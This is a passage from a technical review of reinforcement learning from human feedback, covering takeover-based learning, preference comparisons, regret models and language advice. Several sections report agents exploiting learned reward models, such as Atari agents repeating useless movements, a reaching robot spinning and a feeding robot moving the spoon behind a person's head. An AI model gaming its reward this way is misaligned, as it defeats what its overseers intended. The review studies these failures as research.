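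A bonus for takeovers could teach the agent to make mistakes that lead to them. With a bonus of 0.025 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step takeover earns a discounted total of about 0.46, nearly half the reward of 1 for success. A standard algorithm propagates this value back to the mistake that caused the takeover, so the agent can learn to drop an object because someone will pick it up, which resembles a positive reward cycle.

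Q-OIL prevents this by using two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, has the target

$$r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{bonus}}+\gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the agent's next action. All future value comes from the task critic, so each step under human control gains 0.025 and the earlier mistake gains nothing. The bonus can still affect similar actions in similar states, because the critic is a neural network. RLIF, by contrast, relies on its penalty spreading backwards, since the steps before a takeover may well have contributed to the problem.

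Four people supervised agents on two simulated tasks, using six methods in 48 training runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, while RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, but only one person supervised the training.

Q-OIL also improved a pretrained model that controlled a two-armed robot. The comparison method was the same except that it had no bonus.

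| Task | Success, Q-OIL | Success, no bonus | Human control, Q-OIL | Human control, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% of steps | 25.2% of steps |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% of steps | 23.8% of steps |

Each method had 30 test attempts at the backpack task but only 10 at the pouring task, so the difference in pouring could easily be chance. The advantage also depends on imperfect supervision. In simulations with perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive.

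### Letting the agent ask

Takeovers require someone to watch the agent all the time. Alternatively, the agent can request help. Ensemble-DAgger does this when its networks' outputs differ too much, and Thrifty-DAgger does it when a state seems new or risky.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, base requests on progress instead, much as the supervisors in the Q-OIL study seemed to do. Their method, SPARQ, tracks a measure such as the agent's average score or its distance from the goal. It requests an action from the teacher if this measure worsens by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. Each request uses part of a fixed budget, slightly reduces the agent's reward, and starts a waiting period before the next request.

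They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a table, training for 50,000 steps.

| When the agent asks | Final success | Share of budget used | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls or reverses (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ halved the number of requests compared with asking at every step, but asking at random worked just as well with slightly fewer requests. The experiment therefore shows that occasional help was enough, but not that its timing mattered. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this result to the simplicity of the task. The agent saw only the cube's position and chose where to move the arm. When it asked at every step, it needed only 1.33 requests per success, so most attempts probably lasted a single action,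 leaving little time for progress to stall. A longer task would be a fairer test, but the agent would then need a reliable measure of progress, which is hard to define for many tasks.

### When nobody takes over

Silence after a single action can mean different things from different teachers, and so can a supervisor's decision to leave the agent in control. HG-DAgger ignores the periods when the agent is in control. RLIF gives them a reward of 0, which amounts to approval because a takeover gets −1. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue that letting the agent continue is also feedback, and they turn both takeovers and their absence into constraints on the agent's value estimates. In their driving task, an agent learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. In the heavier traffic used by Cai and colleagues, the same method succeeded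 only 1% of the time.

How much an agent can learn from a supervisor's silence depends on how many mistakes the supervisor catches. Suppose 20% of the agent's actions are mistakes, and the supervisor takes over after 90% of them and after 2% of good actions. An action that passes without a takeover has only a 2.5% chance of being a mistake. If a busier supervisor catches only 20% of mistakes, that chance is 17%, barely below the original 20%. An agent that treats silence as approval would draw the same conclusion from either supervisor's silence.

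An attentive supervisor may still decide not to take over. *MILE* (2025) models this decision as depending on what the person expects the robot to do next, how bad the outcome could be and how much effort a takeover requires. For example, someone who trusts the robot may let it move quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter because they expect it to stop. The lack of a takeover then reflects their belief about the robot's next action, and that belief may be wrong.

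Supervisors who react late cause a different problem, because the silent steps just before a takeover may include the mistake. The people in the Q-OIL study seemed to wait for a stretch of poor progress before taking over, so an agent that treated every earlier step as approved would count the poor progress as approved too. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that late takeovers were less effective at showing agents how to avoid errors. Its method uses the place and time of each takeover, along with limited information from the supervisor about the delay, to estimate which states are likely to lead to a takeover. The agent can then learn to avoid those states even where the supervisor did nothing. In simulation, this worked better than methods that ignored the delay.

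If the agent decides when to ask for help, the person's silence between requests may not indicate whether the agent's actions were right. The person may be doing something else until asked, and the agent can make mistakes that neither of them notices.

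## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

In a preference comparison, a teacher watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. The system decides when to ask, so the teacher doesn't have to watch all the time and the system doesn't have to interpret the teacher's silence between questions. Each answer conveys at most one bit, like a press of "right" or "wrong", but can be easier to generalise from.

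One reason is that the answer covers a whole stretch of behaviour. A teacher who presses "wrong" may be reacting to any of several recent actions, while a teacher who compares two clips has seen what each series of actions led to. Comparisons also cancel out a teacher's general leniency. Someone who presses "right" for almost everything tells the agent very little, but nobody can prefer both clips. If a lenient teacher values every step half a point too highly, two clips of 20 steps each gain 10 points, and the difference between them stays the same. (Ji and Chen used this property when they turned inconsistent ratings into comparisons.)

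A reward model then learns from the answers to predict how good any step is, including steps nobody has judged. TAMER's model of approval could also score unseen behaviour, but the agent used it only to choose its next action. In this method, a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total predicted reward, so the agent can practise for millions of steps using a few hundred answers.

### From answers to a reward

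*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that deep neural networks could learn a reward from comparisons of behaviour. Teachers watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose the better clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair.

The reward model gives every step a predicted reward, r̂. The probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the two totals:

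$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\sum\hat r(\text{clip }1)}}{e^{\sum\hat r(\text{clip }1)}+e^{\sum\hat r(\text{clip }2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the 1952 formula that T-REX also uses. It predicts a 73% preference for the better clip when the totals differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Recent work such as *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses it.

Training adjusts the network to make the teacher's choices more probable. If the teacher picks the clip predicted to have a 73% chance of being chosen, the adjustment is small. If they pick the other clip, it is almost three times as strong. Either way, the chosen clip's predicted reward rises relative to the other's, so a choice can't backfire as weak praise could in TAMER.

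People also make mistakes, even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits the influence of a single careless answer.

The system repeats three steps, all of which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
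2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to the teacher.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The clips change as the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent discovers a useless behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, that behaviour will soon appear in the clips, and the teacher can reject it.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains a drawback of cancelling leniency. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. A reward of +1 per step would produce exactly the same preferences between clips of equal length, but an agent that maximised it would avoid the goal forever. Because these comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards, the positive reward cycle can return. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games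 from the agent and made the robot tasks continue after a fall, so that the endings wouldn't reveal information about the goal. This also removed the incentive to put off finishing, much as Knox and Stone's continuing task did.

When the task has its own reward, designers have to choose how much weight to give the predicted human reward, just as earlier designers had to decide how many points a press was worth. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the predicted human reward by a constant and adds the result to the environment reward at every step.

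### What a few hours of answers can teach

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare examples of the agent's behaviour, gave them one or two sentences about each task, and hid the true reward from the agent. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

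| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning in most, but stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game |

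The last three behaviours have no obvious reward formula, so they are the best argument for the method. However, the researchers taught these behaviours themselves, and each result with human answers on the other tasks comes from a single run.

In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human answers scored higher than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's points. An agent seldom overtook a car by chance, so it seldom earned points, but the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking. Rewarding progress gave the agent guidance that the game's score lacked, and in this case it didn't trap the agent in a loop.

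Two further tests used simulated answers to examine parts of the design. In the robot tasks, the agent needed far more comparisons to do equally well when they were between single frames instead of clips. When all the comparisons came at the start of training, agents learned to exploit the reward model. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

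### Demonstrations and better questions

Learning from comparisons is slow at first because the agent's early clips are often equally bad. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also point out, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, that a person comparing clips conveys only a few hundred bits an hour. Their agent first copied an expert's demonstrations and then learned from comparisons. In one version, the system also created comparisons automatically by marking clips from the demonstrations as better than the agent's early clips.

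The experiments covered nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each. A program that knew the true score answered most of them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations did better after about 1,100 comparisons than one without them after 6,800. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Pong and Enduro, comparisons let the agent surpass the expert, which it couldn't do by only copying the expert's play.

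Human answers worked about as well as simulated ones in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. In some places, this let the agent collect predicted reward by repeating a useless movement. The same preference helped in Enduro, so its usefulness depends on whether the agent can keep collecting the reward without making progress.

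Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward models, so their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. A reward model that had worked for training one agent was therefore not safe for training another without further feedback from a teacher.

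*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of answers needed from the teacher without using demonstrations. Before the teacher compares any clips, the agent earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show a variety of behaviour. The agent also reuses its past experience, and the system recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changes. Unlike the stored praise in Deep COACH, the comparisons stay valid as the agent improves, because the better of two clips is still the better one.

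With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of Christiano's method, given the same number of answers, did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 human answers instead of 900, though researchers again gave the answers, and they judged the flips from video without a score.

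Carefully choosing which pairs of clips to ask people about has not reliably improved learning. It seems worthwhile because an answer that the reward model already predicts with 95% confidence conveys at most 0.29 bits on average. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but this made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found the same method no better than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs helped a four-legged robot learn to walk, but did not help in two simpler tasks. A reward model can be uncertain about a pair because it has something to learn from the answer, or only because the two clips are almost equally good.

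More recent systems also learn how the environment responds to actions, so they can plan as well as learn by trial and error. *UBP2* (2026) learns both these responses and the reward without earlier data or a pretrained model. *RENEW* (2026) uses comparisons to correct the agent's predictions about the environment rather than to specify its goal.

### Total reward or regret?

The Bradley–Terry formula, as used above, assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward collected during it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. One clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total because the car has lost no reward yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

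They propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(\text{start})-\left(\sum r+V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where V* is the value of a state for an agent that acts perfectly from then on. On the four-by-four board, every move pays −1 except the one that reaches the goal, which pays +1. Suppose two agents start four moves from the goal, where V* is −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2. One takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away. Both collect −2. The first ends two moves from the goal, where V* is −1 + 1 = 0, so its regret is 0. The second ends six moves from the goal, where V* is −4, so its regret is 4. A model based on total reward predicts that a teacher will choose either clip with equal probability. A model that uses regret in the same formula predicts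 a 98% chance of choosing the first.

A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. This resembles COACH, except that the advantages are measured against optimal behaviour rather than the agent's current behaviour.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost one or two dollars. The workers practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

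| Model of the teacher | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.69 |
| Judges total reward | 0.62 |
| Judges regret | 0.57 |

The regret model fits the workers' answers better than the total-reward model, but neither predicts them well. Their errors correspond to giving the answers a typical probability of about 57% for regret and 54% for total reward. Ties account for some of the error, because no model can do better than 50–50 on them. Rewards learned from the answers with either model led to nearly perfect driving when there was plenty of data, but the regret model succeeded more often with fewer than about 100 comparisons.

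The regret model has drawbacks too, because it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour and requires the learner to calculate V* for each reward it considers. Knox and colleagues could only approximate V*, even on this small grid.

Most systems still assume that people judge behaviour by total reward, so *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people actually judge by regret. The reward model then learns something close to the advantage of each action over perfect behaviour. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), an agent that maximises this still learns an equivalent best policy. This is because the advantage is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others, so any other choice lowers the total.

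That reassurance holds only while the environment stays the same. Suppose someone puts a wall on the board just below the goal. Before the wall appeared, "up" was the best action on the square beneath it, so its advantage was 0. If the agent treats the old advantages as reward, it can push against the wall forever without penalty, whereas the first step of a detour is penalized. The true reward of −1 per step would send it around the wall. An agent that treats advantages as reward can therefore behave perfectly in training even though it has learned only a route to the goal.

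### Accurate predictions, failing robots

A reward model can also fail because it relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons from a simulated teacher that never made mistakes, and checked its accuracy on comparisons it hadn't seen. Then they trained robots to maximise the learned reward.

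| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots did maximise the learned reward. In the reaching task, the failing robot collected 45.0 points of it on average, while a robot trained on the true reward collected 3.4.

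For example, in nearly all of the feeding robot's training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is measured in centimetres from the mouth, with positive numbers in front and negative numbers behind. The rules "closer to 0 is better" and "lower is better" rank those clips in the same order. The reward model learned something like the second rule, which gives more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

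In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement had been slightly more common in good clips, so the model gave a small reward per unit of speed. This made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the robot could spin much faster than anything in the training clips, so the reward added up.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as speed greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot, which had misused a relevant input. Errors by the simulated teacher made the robots behave much worse, often without lowering the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

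Missing information reduced success even more. In a separate feeding test, robots succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant information, but only 4% when it couldn't detect the food. These robots brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, because the true reward still penalised every spill.

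Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before the robots began training, so the teacher never saw a robot spinning. In the loop used by Christiano and colleagues, the teacher would have seen the spinning in new clips. Continued questions would probably have corrected the spinning and the spoon behind the head, just as they prevented lasting exploitation in the Atari experiments. But they couldn't have taught the reward model about spilled food, because the model had no way of detecting it.

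### Presses, demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that very different kinds of feedback can all be read as choices. The teacher picks one option from a set, and usually, but not always, prefers options that lead to higher reward. The probability of choosing option c is

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

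where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the teacher picks the best. With two clips as the options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What the teacher does | What they are choosing between |
|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route they could have taken |
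| Presses "right" or "wrong" | What the agent did and what they expected it to do |
| Switches the agent off, or doesn't | Stopping here and carrying on |

A "wrong" therefore means that the teacher would have preferred the behaviour they expected. Suppose the agent takes a route worth −2, and β is 1. A teacher who expected a route worth −4 has an 88% chance of pressing "right", while one who expected a route worth −1 has a 27% chance. This could explain why people praised a dog that had improved but punished one that took the same step after doing better earlier.

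Every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward, so an agent can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. On the board whose middle may be muddy, the original demonstration along the edge was equally good with or without mud. Once the wall is up, the agent could ask the teacher to compare the short detour through the middle with the long way back around the edge. Without mud, the routes score −2 and −8, so a teacher with a β of 1 would choose the long one only 0.25% of the time. With mud, the scores are −10 and −8, and the teacher would choose the long one 88% of the time. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a single choice of the long route makes mud 99.7% likely.

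The example also suggests starting with demonstrations and then using comparisons, because a demonstration rules out many rewards at once and a comparison can then settle a specific question about those that remain. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues let an agent request whichever kind of feedback it would learn the most from about the reward. Demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later, which is the order Ibarz and colleagues had chosen by hand.

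The weakness of this account is that the agent often has to guess the options. It can't observe what a teacher expected, and a teacher giving a demonstration may never have thought of the best route. If the agent assumes the wrong options, it can be confident in a false conclusion.

### Tests of several kinds of feedback

Comparisons are popular partly because people find them easier to give than scores. Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons are also better for learning by training some reward models on each clip's exact total reward instead. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

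Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made a broader test with six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving:

- ratings of clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations
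- comparisons between two such groups

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained reward models on about 10,000 examples and then trained agents on the learned rewards. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons of clips across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons between groups of situations generally did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Descriptions also held up better than ratings or comparisons of clips when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

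These results don't show which kind of feedback a person should give. The simulated descriptions contained the average true reward of each group, which no human teacher could supply 10,000 times. The simulated ratings never drifted during a session, although drift in real people's ratings is a main reason to prefer comparisons. A demonstration also takes much longer than a rating, so equal numbers of examples don't require equal effort.

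Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted the agent's performance. In one walking task, the agents did badly even though the learned rewards agreed closely with the true one. Agents controlling a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance when trained on rewards that agreed much less. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback in one task but did no better than a typical one in another, so more varied feedback isn't always better.

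In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) still used comparisons but let the teacher compare whole groups of clips. Their interface arranges the clips in a circular chart by similarity. The teacher selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and picks the better group. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the system turns this one judgement into eight pairs. Using the interface, they taught the one-legged robot a double backflip in 34 minutes with 1,032 pairs.

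They then simulated three kinds of teacher on six tasks, each making about 400 comparisons. One compared pairs, one compared groups suggested by an algorithm, and one chose its own groups. In all six tasks, the teacher that chose its own groups produced better agents than the one that compared pairs, and the average gain was statistically significant. They report the average gain as 69.34%, which is evidently a difference on a normalised scale, not a percentage of the score from pairs.

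Because a judgement about groups yields many pairs, the researchers also ran a test in which every teacher supplied the same number of pairs.

| Simulated teacher | Pairs from the main test | Average normalised score with equal numbers of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips at a time | 400 | 0.58 |
| Compares groups suggested by an algorithm | 1,209 | 0.00 |
| Chooses its own groups to compare | 690 | 0.92 |

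Groups suggested by the algorithm now did significantly worse than single pairs, so their benefit in the main test came from quantity. Groups chosen by the simulated teacher still seemed to do better than single pairs, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.078). The simulated teacher also used the true rewards to spread its choices evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. A real teacher would have to find such a spread by looking through the clips.

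## Advice in ordinary language

When someone compares two clips, they show which one they prefer, but not why. They could explain the reason in words and say when their advice applies. But the agent first has to connect the words to what is on the screen, and people often don't say which cases they mean.

### A3PS: advice in place of presses

Tasrin and colleagues built A3PS (Automated Advice Aided Policy Shaping) to replace the presses in policy shaping with advice. Nobody advises the agent while it plays. A3PS learns from sentences that people wrote beforehand and generates similar advice for each new screen. It has three parts:

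- The experience-driven agent learns from environment reward. It receives the last four screen images and a list of the goals it has already reached, and gives each action a score.
- The advice generator is a network of the kind that writes captions for photographs. It turns the current screen into a sentence, such as "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel".
- The advice-driven agent receives the screen and the generated sentence, and also gives each action a score.

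Tasrin and colleagues trained the advice generator and the advice-driven agent in advance and then froze them. During play, A3PS combines the two sets of scores:

$$\text{softmax}\big(\alpha A_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)A_{\text{exp}}\big)$$

Here A_adv contains the scores based on advice, and A_exp contains those based on experience. The agent takes the most probable action. The weight α falls by 0.2 every 2,000 games and reaches 0 at about game 6,000, which implies that it starts at about 0.6.

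Suppose moving up scores 3 from advice and 0 from experience, while waiting scores 0 from advice and 2.5 from experience. With α at 0.6, the totals are 1.8 for moving up and 1.0 for waiting, so the frog moves up. With α at 0.4, they are 1.2 and 1.5, so it waits. Before the advice fades, it therefore has to lead the frog to the goal often enough for experience to favour moving up as well.

The advice came from 1,935 examples in which online workers explained why an action was right in a given game state. A3PS used 1,741 for training and the rest for tuning. Tasrin and colleagues removed common words from the sentences so that the network would focus on the important ones. Standard lists of common words include "if", "not" and "before", so this step may have deleted some of the conditions that make advice useful.

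Tasrin and colleagues compared A3PS with the same agent without advice on the two versions of Frogger described earlier. In the version with dense environment reward, which also deducted 5 points for waiting in the starting row and 1 point for waiting elsewhere, A3PS soon played well, while the agent without advice took thousands of games to catch up. In the version with sparse reward, which had no penalty for waiting, the agent without advice stopped trying to reach the goal. A3PS learned to reach it and continued to do so after the advice had faded out, so the advice had helped it find rewards it could learn from.

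These results don't show that words were responsible. The comparison agent never received the 1,741 human examples. Each example also identified a suitable action, so it could convey more than a press. The sentences generated during play can't contain anything about the situation beyond what is on the screen, which the advice-driven agent receives anyway. They might still help it pick out what matters, such as the tunnel, but testing this would require a version trained on the same actions without the sentences. The experiments covered only one game and included no agent taught by presses, so they don't test the claim that language generalises better than binary feedback.

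### The same actions with and without words

The system that inspired A3PS came closer to such a test. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) used a grid version of Frogger. They trained 1,000 agents to move forward one row on a training map and recorded the agents' moves. A program then described each move, using a grammar based on sentences from people. A network learned to translate each description back into the action and the contents of the three-by-three block of squares around the frog.

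On a new map, the system finds the stored sentence that best fits the frog's surroundings. The network then gives a probability for each action. In policy shaping, these probabilities replace the ones from the teacher's labels. As in A3PS, the advice loses influence as the agent gains experience.

For comparison, another agent received the same recorded moves as "right" labels, without sentences. Harrison and colleagues tested the agents on three new maps with different densities of obstacles, and the agents with language learned fastest on every map. When a fifth of the frog's actions failed at random, only the agents with language settled on a good policy for the medium-density map within 25,000 games.

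This is better evidence than the A3PS test, but the agent with labels apparently used ordinary policy shaping, while the agents with language also had a network that could apply lessons to similar positions. The network may have mattered more than the words, as one odd result suggests. On two of the three maps where actions worked reliably, simulated teachers who chose a random type of description 40% of the time produced better agents than those who did so 20% of the time. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the extra errors stopped the network from fitting its training data too closely, but the result could also mean that accurate wording wasn't very important.

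### Instructions as extra reward

Advice can also shape the reward. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) presents LEARN, a system that rewards an agent for behaving as an instruction describes. The researchers cut recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge into 2,708 three-second clips and collected 6,870 usable descriptions from online workers. They then trained a network to judge whether a description matched the mix of actions in a clip.

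While the agent plays, LEARN calculates what fraction of its steps so far used each action. It sets φ to the probability that this mix matches the instruction minus the probability that it doesn't. The extra reward at step t is

$$\gamma\,\phi_t-\phi_{t-1}$$

If a jump raises the probability of a match from 0.6 to 0.8, φ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives an extra reward of 0.39. This reward has the potential-based form described earlier, so a misleading instruction can slow the agent down but doesn't change which policy is best.

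Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks that gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching a particular place and no reward otherwise. The test rooms contained familiar kinds of objects in new layouts. Over 500,000 steps, agents with instructions completed a task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 for agents without them. Goyal and colleagues report this as a 60% improvement, although the figures work out to 69%. Instructions significantly sped up learning in 11 tasks, slowed it in one and made no significant difference in three.

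The harmful case involved the word "jump". Players usually jump while moving left or right and describe all these actions as "jump", so the network had trouble linking the word to the correct action. LEARN also does not use the screen or the order of the actions, so "Jump over the skull while going to the left" encourages jumping and moving left even when no skull is nearby.

Incomplete descriptions also caused problems. In one task, the agent had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. Two of the three descriptions mentioned going down, and both sped up learning. The third left it out, so LEARN discouraged downward moves and the description gave no significant benefit. Instructions still helped in most tasks, but LEARN used them mainly as hints about which buttons to press and made little use of the detail that makes language more precise than right-or-wrong feedback.

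### Recommending instead of judging

People also seem to teach differently when they can say which action to take. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students to train an agent in Mountain Car. Ten gave evaluative advice, judging the car's last action as right or wrong. The other ten gave informative advice, recommending left or right for the next action. Everyone used two keys, had about half a second per step and knew the best strategy beforehand.

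The students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as those who judged actions (p = 0.037), and their advice was correct almost twice as often. They also took a larger share of their opportunities to advise, but this difference is less certain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of another of their results. Among the students who judged actions, 66% of the feedback was positive, which matches the bias towards praise in earlier studies.

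Reaction time probably explains much of the difference in accuracy between recommendations and judgements. The best strategy is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel, so a recommendation to go right is usually still correct one step later. A late judgement can be applied to a different action from the one the person meant, because an untrained agent keeps changing what it does. Reaction time would also explain why recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. The experiment didn't spread each judgement over earlier steps as TAMER does, so it probably understates how accurate judgements can be.

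Recommending an action is harder when the teacher has to specify an exact angle or speed. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, let the teacher give a relative cue instead, such as "more to the left". A network learns to predict the correction for any state and action. The agent proposes an action, adds the predicted correction, and repeats this until the correction becomes very small or it reaches a limit on the number of repetitions:

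$$a_{k+1}=a_k+\hat h(s,a_k)$$

A robot heading 60° too far to the right would need three corrections of 20°. The network can predict the cue in new states without more feedback from the teacher. During training, the agent uses these corrections in every second episode, so it still explores by itself, and it eventually stops using them.

Schiavi and colleagues used simulated teachers to compare cues with presses in a billiards game and in a navigation task for a four-legged robot. It took five times as many presses as cues to get the same benefit in billiards, and almost ten times as many in navigation. This is partly because a random direction is nearly always wrong, so another "wrong" label adds very little information. The table shows the estimated information per label when one direction out of a full circle is correct, based on the margins of error that the simulated teachers allowed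 for presses.

| Task | Margin of error | One press | One cue | Estimated advantage | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 5° either side | 0.18 bits | 1.16 bits | 6 times | 5 times |
| Navigation | 20° either side | 0.50 bits | 1.39 bits | 3 times | almost 10 times |

The estimate is close for billiards but far too low for navigation, where the network may also have generalised more easily from cues. Learning from demonstrations in navigation took even fewer labels than learning from cues, 50 to 100 compared with 350 to 500, though demonstrations did no better than cues in billiards.

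The researchers also gave 500 cues themselves in under 40 minutes, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". The resulting policy, which they trained only in simulation, guided a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. Cues were less useful for correcting large mistakes. A robot moved to a very different environment succeeded 68% of the time. Allowing the learned cues to turn it by up to 180° reduced its success rate to 61%, while a perfect adviser allowed to turn it just as far raised the rate to 93%.

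### Advice applied too widely

A mistaken recommendation for a single step does little lasting damage. Bignold and colleagues warn that errors are more serious when an agent stores general advice and applies it to similar states. Even correct advice can do harm if the agent uses it where the person didn't intend it to apply.

Learning from advice in ordinary language is easy to study with language models because they can already interpret comments. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues for training on the comments themselves, since converting them into numbers can be arbitrary. Griffith and colleagues made the same objection to converting button presses into numbers. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to train on comments. In the first, the model answers,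 receives a comment and tries again, and is then trained to make its first attempts more like its second. In the second, the model also learns to predict the comments.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied comments that should apply only in some contexts, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. A model that learns this too broadly might also drop emojis from messages to friends. Their method, C3PO, turns one comment into a set of training examples:

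1. GPT-4, a large language model, writes prompts to which the comment applies, along with similar-looking prompts to which it doesn't. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection.
2. The model being trained answers all of them.
3. Where the comment applies, the model also revises its answer to follow it.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer its revised answers where the comment applies and to reproduce its original answers everywhere else.

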